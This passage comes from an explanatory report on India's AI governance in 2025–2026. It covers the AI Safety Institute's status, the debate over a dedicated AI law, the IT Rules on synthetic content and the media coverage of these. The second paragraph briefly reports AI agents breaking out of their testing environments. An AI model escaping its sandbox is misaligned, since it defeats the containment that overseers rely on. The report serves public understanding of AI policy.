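Most likely, the institute exists as a programme within the IndiaAI Mission, with a name, a mandate and a call for partners, but the government has not formally constituted it as an organisation. IndiaAI's claim that it "has been established" is true only of the programme. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) paraphrases the October remark, so the wording can't settle the institute's legal position. But the remark fits the March evidence, and Shrivastava had no reason to understate the mission's progress.

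The Hindustan Times article, published six days before that report, was therefore closer to the truth than the official claim of 2025. According to the caption under its picture, others would define what AI safety means for the developing world if India waited. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) had made a related point in September, calling for independent checks on AI systems after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of their testing environments. The Guidelines committee, with Ravindran as chair, had assigned that kind of work to the institute ten months earlier.

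There is little sign that the institute has begun testing. At the event where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa, an AI professor at IIT Jodhpur, said that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". That is a sweeping claim, and the gender bias project may yet make it out of date. Still, the first task in the institute's mandate included Indian benchmarks, and Shrivastava measured progress by the number of projects funded, not systems evaluated.

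In its call for partners, IndiaAI gave applicants a MeitY contact address labelled for a fellow working on the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international alliance. This is slight evidence that the institute had few staff of its own at the time. Staff numbers and the names of the partners chosen in 2025 would show the institute's progress more clearly.

Access to the most advanced models is a separate problem. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, already works with the Indian government's e-governance division on citizen services and with CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, on defending against attacks. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic To Set Up Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* (2026) mentions both partnerships as background to a laboratory the company plans to open in early 2027. Neither partnership replaces independent testing of Anthropic's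 models.

AI companies also made voluntary commitments at the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026. They promised more transparency about how people use AI and better evaluation across languages. Better evaluation across languages fits the institute's mandate, but the commitments, as the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology describes them, do not include giving the institute models to test before release.

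India started late in international work on AI safety. It had not yet announced its institute when the international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024, and it was not one of the ten members. In October 2026, just after China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents, Shrivastava said that India and other countries should help to shape any regulations that followed.

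None of the MediaNama articles discussed above is mainly about the institute. It is unclear whether the site covered Vaishnaw's announcement or later checked what the government had delivered. The call for partners would be a good place to start such a check. Its deadline passed on 9 July 2025, so reporters could ask the government whom it chose, what it paid them and what they have produced.

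## Why did India prefer to do without an AI law, and did that last?

The Indian government argued that existing laws covered most AI risks, that early regulation could slow adoption, and that new rules should wait for evidence of harm. It held this position in public until June 2026, when Vaishnaw said that India needed a new law. By 6 December, the government had not published the consultation paper meant to precede that law.

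### The case for waiting

Many harms people cause with AI, such as fraud by impersonation, are already illegal. On 19 December 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that it could rely on existing laws and industry regulators, and that India did not need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). *Laws to Mitigate the Risks of AI* (2026), in the government's magazine New India Samachar, listed the IT Act and the criminal code among the laws that apply.

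Courts have used these laws against deepfakes. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) reports that on 1 July 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts after the MP Raghav Chadha complained of deepfakes and altered images. On 24 July the same court refused the news agency ANI a temporary order against OpenAI, finding that the copyright exception for fair dealing covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's articles for training. The January 2025 subcommittee had thought the exceptions too narrow for most training. The ruling is preliminary, but it shows that judges can apply an old statute to AI without new legislation.

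The government also worried about slowing adoption. S. Krishnan, the IT secretary, said in November 2025 that "regulation is not the priority today" because there was so much room for innovation, Outlook Business reported in *Govt to Focus on Innovation in AI Space, Regulate When Required*. At an industry meeting, he said the government would avoid new AI laws unless they were absolutely necessary, according to The Mainstream's *Government prefers existing laws over new AI regulations to protect innovation*. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the Guidelines committee, said it deliberately kept the word "regulation" out of the title so that nobody would think the document was meant to throttle adoption.

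The third reason was that a law written too early may deal with the wrong problem. In 2023 MeitY was mainly worried about deepfakes. By July 2026 it was also studying limits on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. A law passed in 2023 might have needed rewriting within three years. The March 2024 advisory also supports waiting, because MeitY had to drop the advisory's permission requirement after two weeks.

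Vaishnaw doubted that a law would make AI safe. He said many parts of the world treat safety as a legal challenge, whereas India had set up a network of institutions to work on specific technical problems. He gave the example of deepfake detection at IIT Jodhpur in Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*.

None of this ruled out a later law. Krishnan promised in November 2025 that if the need arose, the government would "not be found wanting".

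### Objections and replies

The Internet Freedom Foundation objected mainly that the Guidelines gave people no new enforceable rights, especially against the state. In an analysis that The Wire republished in November 2025 as *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, the foundation pointed out that failed biometric matches can already exclude people from food rations. The Guidelines do not guarantee such people a human alternative to an automated system, create a tribunal to hear their complaints, or require public registers of the algorithms used in welfare and policing. The foundation wanted the rules to be based on the constitutional rights to equality, free expression and privacy, with the strictest duties for government bodies.

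In its December statement, the government described the Guidelines as risk-based and said that the IT Act and data protection law could address many of the risks. It named bias, discrimination and exclusion among the possible harms. But the offences in the IT Act do little for a family wrongly cut off from welfare. The family could go to court, because the constitution already binds the state, but it would first have to learn that an algorithm had made the decision. According to the foundation, recent changes to India's freedom of information law have made that harder to find out, particularly where private contractors run public systems. The problem is likely to grow, because ministries made about 762 suggestions for using AI after the February 2026 summit.

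A second objection concerns self-regulation. In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (Sinha, 2025), the policy analyst Amber Sinha called the Guidelines "conspicuously light" on accountability and liability. He noted that they recommended graded penalties but also warned that accountability measures could stifle innovation. Deepfakes, a politically sensitive subject, were the only AI problem the government had singled out for regulation, while facial recognition in public services had gone largely unregulated.

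The government replies that voluntary measures are only the first stage. According to the Internet Freedom Foundation, companies would first adopt commitments and publish test results, and MeitY would consider making some of them compulsory if they proved inadequate after nine to twelve months. This is a reasonable way to learn which rules are needed if somebody checks whether companies keep their promises. The foundation objected that the new oversight bodies would have no independent legal mandate and no clear power to stop a harmful system.

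The third objection is that existing laws do little good if nobody enforces them. The Guidelines committee itself identified a lack of predictable and timely enforcement as the main problem in many cases, but Sinha found that it offered no substantive remedy. Krishnan and the December statement both relied on the data protection act, which doesn't take full effect until 13 May 2027.

Court cases from 2026 also show the limits of enforcement. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to wrongdoing. The judges asked why platforms lacked effective ways to deal with clearly abusive material without making victims go to court. Few victims can afford to sue. A month earlier, the Madras High Court had to direct the police to investigate promptly after someone altered and circulated images of an Indian woman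 living in Singapore.

But a new act would depend on the same police and courts, so weak enforcement is at least as much an argument for more staff and training as for legislation. A law would help most where the current rules are unclear or no regulator has authority.

Chatbots are one such case. The MP Manish Tewari asked in mid-2026 whether they count as intermediaries under the IT Act and so qualify for its safe harbour. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied that it depended on the service, what the AI system did and the provisions involved, according to Nadkarni. He added that the IT Act applies to computer resources and intermediaries whatever technology they use. His reply supports the claim that AI is not outside the law, but chatbot companies can't tell from it whether they can be sued. In November 2025, the Guidelines committee had asked for an amendment to settle this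 question.

### How the policy changed in 2026

Most of the steps that the government took or promised in 2026 bind nobody:

| Date | Step | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| January | The Principal Scientific Adviser's office publishes a white paper on techno-legal governance. | Nobody |
| 20 February | Amended IT Rules on synthetic content take effect. | Online platforms |
| 30 March | A parliamentary committee recommends exploring a comprehensive AI law. | Nobody; the government may decline |
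| 30 March | MeitY publishes further draft amendments to the IT Rules. | Nobody until MeitY issues final rules |
| April | The government forms the AI Governance and Economic Group. | No company; the group coordinates ministries |
| June | The Reserve Bank orders a review of cyber risks from advanced AI. | Banks and other firms it regulates |
| 24 June | The Reserve Bank publishes draft guidance on the risks of models, including AI. | Nobody while it is a draft |
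| 9 July | Krishnan says that the government will begin drafting AI regulation. | Nobody |
| 8 October | Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper within a month. | Nobody |
| 23 October | Vaishnaw says that AI's risks now warrant a law. | Nobody |
| 6 December | The Hindustan Times reports that the consultation paper is late. | Nobody |

The January white paper continued the Guidelines' policy. It proposed combining legal safeguards, industry rules and technical controls, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian Govt Unveils White Paper On Techno-Legal Framework To Strengthen AI Governance*. For example, a developer might build a system that labels every image it makes, but can leave the label out if no law requires it.

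The February rules created such a duty for platforms. MeitY had proposed them in October 2025 and, after hearing objections, narrowed the definition of synthetic content to exclude routine and good-faith uses, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). It issued the final version on 10 February and gave platforms ten days to comply. They had to label synthetic material, record its origin and answer complaints faster, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). Hairsine (2026) reported in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* that the deadline for removing content at the authorities' request fell from 36 hours to three.

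Some of the people who wanted binding rules disliked the February rules. The Internet Freedom Foundation and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate raised concerns about the three-hour deadline in a report on AI and Indian democracy, which Newslaundry covered in *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India's AI governance* (2026). A platform with three hours to act has little time to check whether a video is unlawful or merely embarrassing to an official, so it may remove both kinds. The foundation's objection is consistent with its support for binding rules, because it wanted the law to restrain powerful users of AI, including the state, while the February rules pressured platforms to obey the authorities quickly.

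On 30 March parliament's committee on communications and information technology asked the government to explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI. It also suggested age restrictions on certain platforms, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026). In August the committee welcomed MeitY's draft changes on deepfakes and misinformation and urged the government to bring them before parliament as soon as possible, The Week (2026) reported.

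Meanwhile, industry regulators were acting under their existing powers. In early June the Reserve Bank gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against cyberattacks using advanced AI. Its deputy governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, said the government was discussing "Mythos-class" models, a reference to an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Reserve Bank's draft guidance of 24 June would cover AI models that lenders buy from other companies as well as those they build. By July, AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) was 21 pages long and had sections on the competition, securities and banking regulators and on CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency.

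The Reserve Bank's speed is good evidence for the government's original argument. A regulator that knew its industry and already had power over it could impose a duty within weeks. Relying on existing regulators works less well for a general-purpose chatbot or a system used by a welfare department, because neither has an equivalent regulator.

Vaishnaw changed the government's position on a law in an interview with the news agency PTI in June. He said India needed a new law because the world of AI was very different from that of 2000, when parliament passed the IT Act. The difference was just as great in December 2025, when the government said existing laws were enough.

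Krishnan gave a fuller explanation on 3 July, at a cybersecurity event in Delhi. He said new rules under existing laws had dealt adequately with the first concerns about AI, but "we may need to make a new law" as the threats changed. Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* that he gave no timetable. Six days later, he said the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting. The setting of his first remarks and the Reserve Bank's recent order suggest that models capable of serious cyberattacks helped change the government's mind, though neither he nor Vaishnaw clearly said so.

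Later that month, the Indian Express reported that MeitY was considering a separate AI act instead of putting all the new provisions in the IT Act. The ideas included limits on how independently AI agents may act and a requirement for consent before imitating someone's face or voice. Vision IAS's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026), a summary for civil service exam candidates, also lists regulatory sandboxes for finance and public services and limits on the data agents may keep. MeitY was also discussing who should be liable for what a model produces. MeitY released no draft bill when the report came out, and Anantam IAS's *India's Emerging AI Law* (2026) rightly describes these ideas as proposals under study.

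On 8 October Vaishnaw said it was time for a regulatory framework and promised a consultation paper within a month. It would cover subjects including safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and skills, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Krishnan had said in July that existing law had coped with deepfakes, but Vaishnaw treated them as a major concern because their quality was improving quickly.

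Vaishnaw kept much of the old approach. He said AI "cannot be regulated by law alone", that India needed techno-legal solutions and that industry had to take primary responsibility for the risks. The planned law could therefore still be light, with a few duties for the most serious risks and voluntary measures for the rest.

On 23 October he went further, telling the NDTV World Summit in Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law and more regulation. He called for human oversight of AI systems and for the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating them. But he set out no duties for the industries he named, such as banking and insurance, and gave no date for the paper. Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, also reported that the government was preparing to consult on legislation in the coming weeks.

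The paper had not appeared by 6 December. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, and the Hindustan Times linked it to global concerns about AI and encryption. Fast-moving technology, now a reason for delay, had earlier been a reason not to legislate and then a reason to legislate. The explanation may be sincere, since a paper on AI safety would soon be outdated if it ignored a major change in what models can do. But models will keep improving, so the ministry will eventually have to publish something slightly out of date.

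### How MediaNama covered the change

MediaNama followed the question of a separate AI law closely, and in December 2025 it published *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (Rohit Singh, 2025), which took Krishnan's remarks from a report by The Week. The headline linked the government's reluctance to pass an AI law to its failure to produce the broader act it had promised. More than three months later, PRS's summary of the parliamentary committee's report still described the Digital India Act as under formulation, a less informative description of its progress than MediaNama's "stalled".

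On 27 January 2026 MediaNama covered the white paper in *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law* (Bansal, 2026). Free Press Journal presented the same paper as a way to build trust, support innovation and make India a leader in responsible AI. MediaNama's headline was more useful to a company wondering whether to expect a new statute, but "rejects" may be too strong. Bansal opens by saying that the paper argues for technical controls and existing legal instruments "rather than proposing" a separate law, which does not necessarily mean that the paper opposes one.

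The headline of 2 April also went further than the text. *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law* (Amit Singh, 2026) opens by saying that the committee wanted the government to examine whether such a law was feasible. Telecomlive's *Parliamentary panel calls for comprehensive AI law* has a similarly overstated headline, since the text uses the word "explore". Both articles contrast the recommendation with the government's view that existing laws were sufficient. Singh also named the measures the ministry was relying on, the 2025 data protection rules and the three-hour removal rule, so readers could judge the ministry's claim.

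MediaNama was most pointed in June, when its headline on Vaishnaw's interview, *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law* (Azdhan, 2026), also said that he was reversing MeitY's position and his own 2023 reply to parliament. The marketing trade site exchange4media was more cautious, reporting in *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* that India "may be heading" towards a dedicated legal framework. Vaishnaw's statement in the interview, "I do think that there is a requirement for a new law", supports MediaNama's firmer wording.

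"Reversing" is fair too, since the government had told parliament less than six months earlier that it didn't need a general AI law. But it had added "at this stage", and Krishnan had always kept the option of legislation open, so what changed was the government's view on whether it was time for a law.
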